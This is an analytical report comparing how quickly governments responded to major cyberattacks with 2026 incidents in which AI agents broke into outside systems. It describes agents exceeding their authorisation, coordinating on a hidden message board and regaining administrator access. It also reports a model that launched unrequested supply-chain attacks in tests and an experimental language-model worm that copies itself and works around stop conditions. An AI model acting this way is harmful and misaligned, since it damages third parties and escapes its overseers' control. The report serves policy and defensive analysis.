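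OpenAI could have told a more senior official sooner. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the company formally told the government. By then OpenAI's security team had had the incident on record for about three weeks.

Once officials knew of the breach, they also tried to control when it was disclosed. On 18 September a minister's adviser noticed reports that OpenAI had revealed six other incidents overseas. OpenAI had reportedly promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Counted from 12 August, the 12-business-day limit would have passed on 28 August, 13 days before the email to Services Australia. The agency's head of information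 security said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about Medicare without mutual consent. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the breach five days later.

The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records, took login details, deleted anything or kept its access, and the government has said much the same. However, the flaw stayed open for the whole 88 days, and someone with worse intentions could have found and used it. Accounts differ on how many other systems the agent reached. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a blog post summarising official documents and press reports, cites the *Guardian* as reporting that the agent reached Services Australia and three others, while HeadTopics counts three government websites in all.

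OpenAI apologised on 29 September and acknowledged that it should have told the government sooner, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary inquiry, which held its hearing on 6 October. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that month that reporting such a breach was currently voluntary and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

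### Anthropic, Google, Meta and the US government's websites

Less is public about the other incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its Claude models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured tests, the earliest in April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company disclosed a fourth incident in September. Its first announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, so the Hugging Face attack may have prompted Anthropic to check its own records.

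Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into outside systems in May, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had breached three companies. NPR had reported on 8 August that a Meta system breached an outside firm during security testing. Any government that relied only on the companies' public statements learned of at least the Anthropic and Google cases months late.

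OpenAI also disclosed on Friday 25 September that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to AP's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) reported that the agents had reached some of the sites' data. The announcement came two days after Albanese's, and in both countries the news that agents had reached government systems came from OpenAI.

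### A government that watched for itself

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, can observe this behaviour directly. It ran agents between 25 and 28 July and reported on those runs in early August, within about two weeks. It did not have to wait for a company to search its records and decide whether to disclose what it found.

The institute's later tests also measured how often models carried out attacks that nobody had requested, which the companies' disclosures do not report. On 28 September, the institute reported that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). The targets were simulated and were outside the task the testers had set,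 and OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse were off. The figures therefore describe how the model behaves with some of its protections removed, which is also how OpenAI was running its models in July.

This kind of testing can warn a government that a model is likely to attack outside systems, but it cannot detect an attack under way at a company. The institute ran its tests two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and nobody outside OpenAI could have seen the message board while the agents were using it.

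### Where the agents ran

None of these agents is known to have installed a copy of itself on someone else's computer. In the Hugging Face attack, the models ran on OpenAI's machines and sent commands out over the internet. METR says the number of agents involved rose quickly because OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July and the new agents found the message board where agents were sharing information.

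The agents left files on an outside account and relayed their commands through a program on another company's servers. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model in a separate test found material that the first group had left inside OpenAI's network and used it to regain administrator access. The malicious package that Anthropic's model wrote also ran on other people's systems, but it was ordinary malware and did not contain the model.

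The evidence is incomplete because METR's data missed a small part of the activity and its researchers had to rely on AI tools, which they said were often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts. However, OpenAI has not reported that any agent kept working after it shut its own systems down, as an agent that had copied itself elsewhere could have done. OpenAI could end the incident by switching off its own computers, which no victim of WannaCry or NotPetya could do.

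### What governments did

Most official reactions so far have been inquiries, advice and plans for legislation. The US steps below are timed from 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, and the Australian steps from the email of 10 September.

| Official step | Date in 2026 | Time since disclosure or email |
|---|---|---|
| Australia begins a rapid review | By 24 September | 14 days |
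| Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | By 11 September | At most 52 days |
| Australia accepts the review's recommendations | 10 November | 61 days |
| Federal Trade Commission confirms an investigation | 30 September | 71 days |
| CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department issue guidance | 16 October | 87 days |
| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | 118 days |

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, an official confirmed to Reuters. Axios reported that the work had been going on for weeks, so the commission took less time to start than the 71 days that passed before the public learned of the investigation. California also acted sooner than the date of its lawsuit suggests, because Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation in September, two months before he sued.

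CISA took almost three months to issue guidance on the agents, compared with about a day for its SolarWinds and Exchange directives. The guidance was voluntary, and a directive could not have bound the AI companies, which owned the systems that needed securing. Johnson called the guidance the federal government's most detailed on securing the environments where companies test AI models.

Several of the recommendations address what went wrong at OpenAI. The agencies asked companies to write policies on when to shut down a test or model, and to have senior executives decide whether to pause or restart a project after hearing the risks. At OpenAI in June, an on-call employee had advised that the test could continue. The agencies also told companies to search their test systems for signs that agents were communicating without permission. OpenAI's staff had found such signs by late May, so that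 advice would have helped only if somebody senior had acted on the results.

The agencies warned against relying on AI systems alone to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that this had become normal practice because the companies produce more records than people can read. The agencies also recommended independent auditors. Critics have complained that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a few small research groups, including METR and Redwood, and have asked why the companies do not use established incident-response firms. OpenAI did hire CrowdStrike, but CrowdStrike worked for the lawyers advising OpenAI. CyberScoop has reported on a bill that would create a federal body to investigate hacks by AI.

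California's case may produce the information that METR's review left out. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law by testing a dangerous product without proper oversight and misleading the public about it. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and said the company had not provided details of dozens of other incidents. The state wants civil penalties and a court order making OpenAI change its practices. If the case reaches the stage where each side must hand over documents, lawyers could ask for the records of the decisions on 27 June and 7 July. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

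Australia moved faster than the United States, perhaps because the hacked system was Australian. *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack* (The News International, 2026) reported the rapid review on 24 September, the day after Albanese spoke. In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents, but it did not publish the findings behind them. Albanese also announced a new regulator with the power to fine AI companies. The legislation is due in parliament in 2027.

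The review asked officials to explore a criminal offence for AI developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, though HeadTopics describes the offence as already agreed. OpenAI is unlikely to face any penalty for the Medicare breach. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

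Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that the time attackers take to use a flaw after its discovery had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. He gave no source for either figure in the published accounts. If the 10-hour figure is roughly right, OpenAI's email went unread in Services Australia's inbox for more than three times as long as an attacker would have needed to use a newly discovered flaw.

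Congress was still taking evidence at the end of the year. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, a statement to two House subcommittees, Leiserson (2026) used three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage to argue that lawmakers needed to strengthen the institutions that deal with them. His institute had posted the statement by 2 December.

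## The cases compared

Companies and private researchers detected most of the seven attacks before any government did, and they did most of the work of stopping them. Governments took months to name a culprit, if they named one at all. The table gives the time from the start of each attack to each later event, and who was responsible for that event. For SolarWinds, the start is the release of the first tampered update, and for PHP it is the start of the campaign that led to the confirmed break-ins. The AI incidents have two rows because a company owned one of the hacked systems and a government owned the other. An official action means a warning, an order or a technical step, not an inquiry.

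| Case and start | Detection | First official action | Detection to official action | Containment | Public attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 25 January 2003 | 20 minutes, network operators | 7½ hours, US federal response centre | 7 hours | About 1 hour at many sites, network operators | Never |
| WannaCry, 12 May 2017 | 2 to 3 hours, hospitals | 8 hours, NHS Digital | 5 to 6 hours | 7 hours, Marcus Hutchins | 220 days, United States |
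| NotPetya, 27 June 2017 | About 1 hour, victims | 7 days, Ukrainian police | 7 days | 3 hours, the attackers stopped | About 7 days, Ukraine; 233 days, Britain |
| SolarWinds, late March 2020 | About 8 months, FireEye | 8½ months, CISA | 2 to 6 weeks | 8½ months for the backdoor, companies; over 16 months for the intruders, agencies | Almost 13 months, United States |
| Exchange, 3 January 2021 | 3 days, Volexity | 59 days, CISA | 56 days | From day 58, server owners | 197 days, United States |
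| PHP flaws, 23 October 2026 | 1 day, a private researcher | At least 2 days before, several governments | Official action came first | Patch 2 days before, PHP project | None so far |
| AI agents at Hugging Face, 11 July 2026 | Within 5 days, Hugging Face | 97 days, CISA and two other agencies | At least 92 days | 2 days at Hugging Face, 18 at OpenAI | None; OpenAI named itself after 10 days |
| AI agent at Services Australia, 19 June 2026 | Up to 54 days, OpenAI | 88 days, Services Australia | At least 34 days | 88 days, Services Australia | 96 days, Australia |

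Ukraine's figure of seven days is the time until the police raid on M.E.Doc, the first official step there with a firm date. Ukrainian agencies may have issued warnings sooner.

### Where the patterns break

SolarWinds is a difficult case for the view that private actors detect attacks first. If the odd traffic that Justice Department staff noticed in May 2020 counts as detection, the government was five to six months ahead of FireEye. FireEye is listed in the table as the first to detect the attack because it was the first to find the backdoor. England's public hospitals were among the first to notice WannaCry, but the worm was easy to notice because it displayed a ransom demand on the screen.

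Officials acted within hours of detection for Slammer and WannaCry, but 56 days after detection for Exchange. All but one of those days passed before Microsoft announced the flaws. Agencies tend to respond within days of hearing about an attack, but whoever discovers it may wait weeks before telling them, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. The response to the Hugging Face attack was slower. The first US guidance came 87 days after OpenAI disclosed its role, though no government system was involved.

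The Medicare case was the only one in which a government contained an attack by itself, because Services Australia owned the portal and could switch it off. After the Exchange attacks, the FBI deleted web shells from hundreds of servers, while owners around the world secured about 370,000 servers in three weeks. Ownership probably explains these differences, and the PHP shutdowns, better than competence does. But owning the network did not guarantee speed, since some federal agencies were still removing the SolarWinds intruders from their networks eight months after CISA's directive.

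Ukraine's security service took about a week to blame Russia for NotPetya, while Britain and the United States took 33 weeks. Relations between Ukraine and Russia were already so bad that an accusation could do little further damage. The later statements agreed with Ukraine's, so the extra seven months added confidence and allied support but did not change the conclusion. Quick accusations are not always so reliable. Early suspicions about Slammer pointed to China, but nobody has ever confirmed them.

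### Why governments take months to name a culprit

Florian Egloff and Max Smeets, who study cyber conflict, have proposed a framework for deciding whether to attribute an attack publicly. It covers what the government knows and how it knows it, how severe the incident was, the geopolitical situation, and what the government can do after naming the attacker. Only part of the framework concerns the technical question of who carried out the attack.

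Companies and researchers can often link an attack to a known group within a week, as they did after WannaCry and NotPetya. Governments also have to decide whether a state was responsible, which depends on whether it ordered the operation, supported it or just tolerated it. One scale of state responsibility has ten steps. An accused government can deny involvement more easily when its link to the operation is looser.

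In November 2017, between 127 and 156 days after the NotPetya attack, the CIA reached high confidence about who was behind it. Britain and the United States publicly named the attacker on day 233, so between a third and almost half of the delay came after at least one agency had reached its conclusion.

In a Dutch case, the technical work is easier to separate from the rest of the response time. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into the organisation's network. The defence ministry announced this on 4 October, almost six months later. Examining the equipment must have taken some of that time, but investigators had known from the start whom they had caught.

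Governments may also wait to protect intelligence sources. Publishing evidence reveals to the accused state what the accuser can see, and the attackers may then abandon servers that an agency, or an ally's agency, is watching. Agencies therefore often want to learn all they can before anyone makes an accusation. But a surprise announcement can also yield intelligence, if agencies can watch the attackers trying to clean up. Governments cannot count on controlling the timing, because several companies may be tracking the same group and any of them can publish first, as Microsoft did when it named Hafnium.

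The political work includes choosing when to make an accusation and agreeing on a statement with allies. In 2014 the United States unsealed charges against Chinese military officers while preparing for a summit with China, and the charges pushed cybersecurity up the agenda. A government may also prefer to complain in private first, or worry that an accusation will prejudice a later trial. Egloff, in *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?*, argues that attribution serves different purposes in the short, medium and long term. A government that mainly wants to establish what states may not do in cyberspace has less reason to hurry than one that wants to stop a campaign.

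Coordinating with allies adds to the delay, though the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have streamlined the process. SWP, a research institute in Berlin, examined five cyberattacks, including WannaCry and NotPetya, and found that the European Union depends heavily on American and British intelligence to attribute such attacks. The EU's 27 members also take longer to agree, so months or years pass between an incident and sanctions (three years for NotPetya).

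The severity of an attack does not predict very well how quickly a government responds. Counting from the day each attack became public, the United States named the culprit faster for SolarWinds, an espionage case, than for WannaCry or NotPetya. It did so even though, under the framework, espionage seems a poor place to start condemning attackers, since most states spy. Federal agencies were among the victims of SolarWinds and held some of the evidence, which may have helped.

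Naming a state can also help defenders while a campaign is running. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said that network administrators patch a flaw faster when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is using it. In the Exchange case, Microsoft linked the attacks to China on the day it released the patch. By the time the White House blamed China in July, owners had long since secured more than 90 per cent of the servers.

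### Attribution in a larger sample

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) is a research database of politically significant incidents. Its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. EuRepoC's *The Cyber Threat Landscape* gave a running total of 4,817 incidents and 591 responses in August 2026. Even if every response concerned a different incident, about seven in eight incidents would have no recorded response.

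According to EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, most attributions come within four months of the start of an incident, although some take 50 months or longer. The American statements on WannaCry, NotPetya, SolarWinds and Exchange took much longer than four months, coming between six and a half and almost 13 months after the attacks began. Most of the gap arises because the tracker includes reports by security companies, leaks by officials and claims by the attackers, and counts each one separately, so an incident that five companies report on appears five times. Official statements and criminal charges take longer, as they did in the seven cases.

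The tracker's figures also depend on where the companies that attribute attacks are based. Slovakia has the largest share of attributions in the European Union because a large security company, evidently ESET, is based there. Most attributions come from democracies, so the tracker contains little evidence of how quickly the Chinese or Russian governments identify who attacked them.

Joint attributions, in which a coalition issues a single statement, are extremely rare in the EuRepoC database. Britain and the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya within hours of each other but in separate statements, so EuRepoC would probably class those as independent. Most attributions in the database involve only one state, and the famous cases are unusual because several governments attributed the same attack.

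EuRepoC finds that attribution has become quicker over time. That may be right, but averages like this can mislead. If incidents are grouped by the year they began, recent years will look fast because the slow attributions have not yet been made. EuRepoC's *Glossary* also measures average attribution time from the year an incident started. If only calendar years are counted, WannaCry's attribution time would be zero years and NotPetya's one, although the attributions took 220 and 233 days.

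### Dwell time in 2025

Security companies publish dwell times every year, but their figures differ widely because they have different customers. The table combines Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers the company's 2025 investigations, with Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), which covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025.

| Sample | Dwell time | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
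| Sophos, customers it already monitored | Median 2 days | Low, because Sophos was watching |
| Sophos, all cases | Median 3 days | Low, because 69% were monitored customers |
| Sophos, organisations that called for help | Median 5 days | Mostly small organisations |
| Mandiant, all cases | Median 14 days | High, because it investigates targeted attacks |
| Mandiant, espionage | Median 122 days | Low, because undetected spies are missing |
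| Mandiant, the BRICKSTORM backdoor | Average 393 days | Old logs are often missing |

The choice of sample can change the median more than any change in defence. Sophos's median fell from four days to two in its previous report because the company added monitored customers to its data, SecurityBrief UK reported. Mandiant's rose from 11 days to 14 between 2024 and 2025, but the share of attacking groups engaged in espionage also rose, from 8 to 16 per cent. Defenders may have been as quick as before against each kind of intruder.

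Another reason all the figures are probably too low is that an intrusion enters the statistics only after someone finds it. Missing logs can also make an intrusion look shorter than it was. Sophos found firewalls that kept logs for only seven days by default, and in some cases for only 24 hours.

The SolarWinds intruders went undetected for about eight months, roughly twice as long as a typical spy in Mandiant's data. Volexity detected the Exchange attacks in three days, which was exceptionally fast by comparison. In Mandiant's data, victims detected 52 per cent of intrusions themselves, learned of 34 per cent from an outside party and learned of 14 per cent from the attackers. In ransomware cases, the attackers were the first to tell the victim 44 per cent of the time. The outside parties include both companies and governments, so government agencies were the first to alert at most about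 a third of the victims.

The time available to install patches has also shrunk, at least for the most sought-after flaws. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that attackers on average exploited a flaw seven days before its patch came out. Sophos, however, found a median of 322 days between the patch and the attack. Mandiant seems to measure when attackers first use a flaw, and Sophos when they use it against a particular customer. The Sophos figure also rests on only 52 cases, over two-thirds of which involved a single flaw in SonicWall firewalls. The Exchange attacks, which began 58 days before the patch, resemble Mandiant's average, while the NHS trusts, which WannaCry hit 59 days after a patch, resemble Sophos's customers.

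Attackers have also become faster at passing on access. Some criminals specialise in breaking in, then hand the access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. Mandiant found that the median time between break-in and handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the groups now prepare the handover in advance. If a defender leaves a minor alert until the next morning, a ransomware gang may therefore already have access.

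Attackers also favour times outside normal working hours. In Sophos's cases, 88 per cent of ransomware attacks came in the evening, at night or at a weekend. These times make up about 70 per cent of the week, so chance would account for most of that share, but not all.

### Attacks that never became famous

The seven cases are well known because they did damage or alarmed governments. If an agency had stopped a worm in its first minute, hardly anyone would have heard of it, so choosing famous cases makes governments look slower than they are. Databases have the same problem to a lesser degree. EuRepoC (2023) includes a foiled operation only if the intruders got into the network at some point, so it omits every attack that defenders kept out. The Dutch operation in The Hague succeeded, but the public did not learn of it for almost six months, and other governments may never announce their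 successes.

Undetected intrusions are missing from every list, which makes defenders look faster than they are. Even some famous cases received no official review. Officials told GAO there would be no formal review of the Exchange response, although PPD-41 calls for one after every incident that has a coordination group.

CISA's early warnings to ransomware targets are the best-documented official successes. Ransomware gangs usually need time inside a network before they encrypt anything. Under its Pre-Ransomware Notification Initiative, CISA collects tips about such break-ins from security researchers, companies and intelligence agencies, and warns the victims. CISA's *JCDC Cultivates Pre-Ransomware Notification Capability* (2023) reported more than 60 warnings between January and late March 2023, including to energy, water and healthcare organisations. CISA issued more than 1,200 warnings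 that year, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that it shared 294 of them with 27 partner countries.

CISA sent more than 2,100 warnings in 2024, and its total since late 2022 had reached 4,300 by August 2025. About 1,000 of those went out in the first seven or eight months of 2025, a slower pace than the year before. The agency estimated that the warnings had saved victims more than $9 billion, or about $2 million per warning. The estimate assumes that the gangs would otherwise have carried out most of the attacks.

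CISA's claims about individual sectors also need care. The agency says that early warnings prevented encryption at no fewer than 154 healthcare organisations in 2023. According to Cybersecurity Dive's summary of the agency's review of that year, CISA warned more than 150 healthcare organisations. The figures are so close that 154 may be the number of organisations warned, in which case CISA counted every warning as a prevented attack. Some organisations probably ignored the warning, and some gangs might have given up anyway.

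Even with generous allowances, hundreds of attacks a year may have ended early because an official sent a warning, and none of them would appear in a list of famous incidents. The programme still fits the pattern of private detection. A person familiar with it told Cybersecurity Dive that it "depends entirely on tips from the cybersecurity researcher community". CISA's part was to find the right person at the victim organisation and warn them quickly.

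One employee, David Stern, sent all the warnings. In late 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ordered him to take a job with its disaster agency in Boston or leave, and he resigned on 19 December. CISA said the programme was continuing, but people familiar with it doubted that his contacts would trust a successor as readily. An opinion article in Mint in October 2026 still gave the number of warnings as more than 4,300, the figure Stern had announced 14 months earlier.

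## What the record suggests about a self-propagating AI system

The earlier cases suggest that governments would react too late to stop a self-propagating AI system, one that installs and runs copies of itself on other machines without human help, if it spread as fast as other malicious software. Governments have reacted to such software more slowly than it spreads. None of the cases involved a self-propagating AI system, and the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 ran on their developers' own computers. A laboratory experiment and two government alerts from 2026 help to test the argument.

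### A worm driven by a language model

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers released a worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The machines ran various versions of Linux and Windows and stood in for a company's servers, workstations and connected devices. Each had at least one weakness that attackers commonly exploit, such as an unpatched flaw or a default password. The researchers ran the test 15 times for seven days each, and nobody intervened after the launch. They published the results in June, before peer review was complete, and withheld details that would help someone copy the worm.

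WannaCry and Slammer each carried a fixed attack, so a patch for one flaw stopped them. The experimental worm used a language model to examine each machine and devise an attack for it. The model was open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run it.

On average the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 62 per cent. Copies made further copies for 5.1 generations on average and seven at most. The researchers also write that the worm took control of 73.8 per cent of the network, but that figure is 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 vulnerabilities. As a share of the 33 machines, it is 70 per cent.

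Only 44 per cent of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and most failures came from mistakes in the attack code that the model wrote. The worm spread anyway because other copies kept trying the same machines.

The researchers also set up three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could look up the public advisories, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm that can turn a new advisory into an attack would give owners much less time to patch than the two months they had before WannaCry.

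### How fast it spread

If the worm grew steadily from one copy to 20.4 in seven days, it doubled log₂ 20.4 ≈ 4.35 times, or about once every 39 hours. That understates its early speed, because the worm was running out of machines to infect. The equation of spread used for Slammer allows for this. Guan and colleagues report that the worm took about five days to reach half the network. For an outbreak that starts on one machine out of 33, the equation gives

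t(half) = ln(33/1 − 1)/β = ln 32/β = 5 × (ln 2/β)

The experimental worm would therefore need five doublings to reach half the network, or about five days at roughly 24 hours per doubling. Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, some 10,000 times as fast, and WannaCry doubled roughly every five minutes, almost 300 times as fast. The experimental worm was slow because the model had to answer hundreds of queries for each target, whereas Slammer needed to send only one packet. It spread more slowly than other malicious software, contrary to what the argument assumes.

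The equation also fits the experiment poorly. It predicts 26 infected machines after seven days instead of 20.4, and accelerating growth at first, whereas the researchers saw roughly linear growth. Linear growth has no single doubling time. At 3.3 new machines a day, the average for the first five days, going from one machine to two takes about seven hours, and going from eight to 16 takes more than two days. One possible reason for the linear growth is that all the copies drew on a shared pool of processors, so a new copy added little computing power.

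The table shows how far the worm would spread from one machine during delays that occurred in the earlier cases, both if it doubled every day and if it added 3.3 machines a day.

| Delay in an earlier case | Length | Machines, doubling daily | Machines, adding 3.3 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of WannaCry to NHS Digital's bulletin | 8 hours | 1 | 2 |
| SolarWinds learning of the backdoor to CISA's directive | 1 day | 2 | 4 |
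| First known Exchange attack to Volexity's detection | 3 days | 8 | 11 |
| Start of the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI linking it to its agents | 9 days | 512 | 31 |
| Dubex's report on Exchange to Microsoft's public warning | 34 days | 17 billion | 113 |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. A network of 33 machines has room for only about five doublings, so the experiment cannot show what would happen after that. Seventeen billion is four times the number of IPv4 addresses, so daily doubling would have to stop long before the 34th day.

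The conditions also favoured the worm, because every machine was vulnerable and could reach every other machine, and none ran security software. The researchers say that an attacker who started with a single computer able to run the model might spread the worm more slowly than they did. But a larger network would give the worm more easy targets before it reached the difficult ones, and better models and faster processors would shorten each attack.

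In both columns, a delay of a few hours makes little difference. Under the 1/β rule from the simulations of worm defences, the outbreak would die out if defenders isolated each infected machine within about 35 hours when the worm doubles daily, or about 56 hours when it doubles every 39 hours. Median dwell times in 2025 were longer, at three days in Sophos's cases and 14 in Mandiant's, so many organisations would be too slow even at these growth rates, unless the worm was easier to notice than a human intruder.

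### The tools attackers already use

Attackers already have AI tools that work faster than the experimental worm. The FBI's 13 November alert, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), describes an open-source program that turns a plain-language goal into commands for AI agents to carry out. In some break-ins, attackers using ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. ARTEX is not a worm, because a person sets it up and gives it a goal.

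If a worm worked at that speed, however, and each copy infected one new machine every three hours, β would be one third per hour and the number of infected machines would double about every two hours. Starting from one machine, the worm would infect about 15 in the time NHS Digital took to send its WannaCry bulletin, and about 3,000 in a day. That is probably too fast for an AI worm today, because three hours describes the quicker break-ins and leaves out the time needed to install a copy, and because ARTEX relies on models running elsewhere. WannaCry, which did not use AI, infected 7,000 computers in an hour.

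The FBI links ARTEX to the theft of personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and to a break-in that gave access to more than 2,250 customers of a cloud backup service.

The warnings came late by the standard of the SolarWinds and Exchange directives. Criminals had used ARTEX since at least August, so the FBI's alert came at least 74 days after the first known misuse. Reports of abuse were circulating by 8 October, when ARTEX's developer took down the code, and Microsoft published an article on the tool a week before the FBI's alert. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) followed on 30 November. By then CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. MeriTalk noted that CISA did not give a number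 or name the agencies.

CISA says that these tools let attackers work faster and try more organisations and more ways in, but do not change the attackers' methods or the flaws they exploit. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre pointed out that the tools favour speed over stealth, so they are likely to stumble into defenders' decoy systems. The FBI found that ARTEX produces a great deal of suspicious traffic, but that defenders have little time to act on the alerts before the attackers finish.

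### Which delays would matter

Whether governments respond more slowly than such a worm spreads depends on when the measurement starts. CISA took about a day to issue its SolarWinds and Exchange directives, and in that time the experimental worm would have spread to only a few more machines.

The longest delays came before officials knew about an attack. A worm could keep spreading during that time unless a company or researcher found it first.

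The delay in responding would depend heavily on what the system did to its victims. Slammer and WannaCry were easy to notice because they disrupted the systems they reached, but an AI system that spread to gain computing power would have no obvious need to damage the machines it used. It might go unnoticed for as long as an espionage intrusion, for which Mandiant's median was 122 days. A slow, quiet system could therefore infect more machines before anyone reacted than a fast, destructive one.

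WannaCry and Exchange showed that containment can be timely even when the government responds late. In both cases containment depended on something central that one person or company could change, a web address for WannaCry and a patch that only Microsoft could write for Exchange. Whether an AI system would have a similar weak point matters at least as much as how quickly officials act.

### What would make it harder to stop

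A single patch would not stop a worm that adapts, because the worm could look for another weakness once an owner had repaired the first. Filtering would also work poorly, as it does against any worm that changes its form, so defenders would have to isolate infected machines one at a time and much sooner.

Nobody could count on a kill switch to stop a self-propagating AI system. WannaCry's kill switch was probably a mistake, and the worm's makers could not remove it from copies that had already spread. Guan and colleagues' experimental worm rewrote parts of its own code several times after an attack or an attempt to copy itself had failed, so a stop condition inside such a program might not survive. The researchers therefore put their containment controls on the computers that hosted the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach them.

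Removing some copies would not stop the rest. The surviving copies could take over the removed copies' work and reinfect cleaned machines.

Taking the program off the internet would probably not help much. ARTEX's developer removed the code in October, but other people had already copied it, and a commercial version was on sale. In early November researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, and the FBI thinks the real number of installations is much higher.

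### What would make it easier to stop

An AI system needs far more computing power than an ordinary worm. Slammer fitted in a 404-byte packet, while the experimental worm's model needed a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with such a processor. Copies on the other machines had to query a model running elsewhere, so they could not have planned an attack without that connection.

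In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a new machine with a suitable processor in 22 of 32 attempts. Defenders could concentrate on machines with such processors, but they would have to isolate every one the worm had taken, because its copies switch to another when one fails. Manufacturers have shipped millions of processors of the types used in the experiment. However, cloud companies own many of them and can see what runs on their hardware and shut it off.

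Experts disagree about whether the most capable models could spread by copying themselves, partly because they have different models in mind. Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, told CBS News that people could not unplug a frontier model after its release because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, a former GCHQ employee, replied that there was no chance of this, because the machines that run such models are in effect supercomputers and "essentially only exist in datacenters".

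Tait is probably right about the largest models today, because few victims own a machine that could run one. His reply does not cover the smaller open-weight model in the experiment, which needed only one processor. A system small enough to run on its victims' computers is less capable, as the worm's failed attacks show, but smaller models are also improving.

Who can stop an AI system depends on where its model runs.

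| Where the model runs | Who can cut it off | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own computers | The developer | OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack |
| A company's online service | The company, once it identifies the account | ARTEX with a commercial model |
| Computers the attacker owns or rents | The hosting company or the police | ARTEX with an open-weight model |
| Infected computers | Each owner separately | The worm experiment |

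A company that sells access to a model can block an account, but the attacker may switch to another supplier. The FBI says ARTEX works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, while attackers mostly use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which are cheap and have no observable safeguards when the user presents the work as security testing. If the model runs on infected computers, no company can withdraw it.

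Responders can start containing an attack before they know who launched it, and they did so in all of the earlier cases. A victim could isolate an infected machine without knowing whether a criminal, a state or an AI system acting on its own had sent the worm. Responders would eventually need to know, because an AI system that was still running could launch the worm again.

### Whether ordinary security is enough

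Several experienced security specialists think established defences can deal with AI attackers. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne told Johnson that people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for arguments about AI doom. Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, said that companies could monitor their agents and limit what they are allowed to do, with some loss of speed and capability.

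In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a swarm of agents could within 6 to 12 months build a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, capable of taking over the whole internet. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the attack would work, how the botnet would survive or how it would evade the police. The worm experiment partly answers his first question, since it shows a model finding its own ways into different machines, though not against defenders or on anything near the scale Amodei described.

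Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry, thinks the security industry is selling fear. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), a post on his MalwareTech blog, he points out that the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours in 1988. He argues that known defences, none of which requires AI, stop even the fastest attacks. They include dividing a network into sections, changing passwords regularly and isolating suspicious machines automatically.

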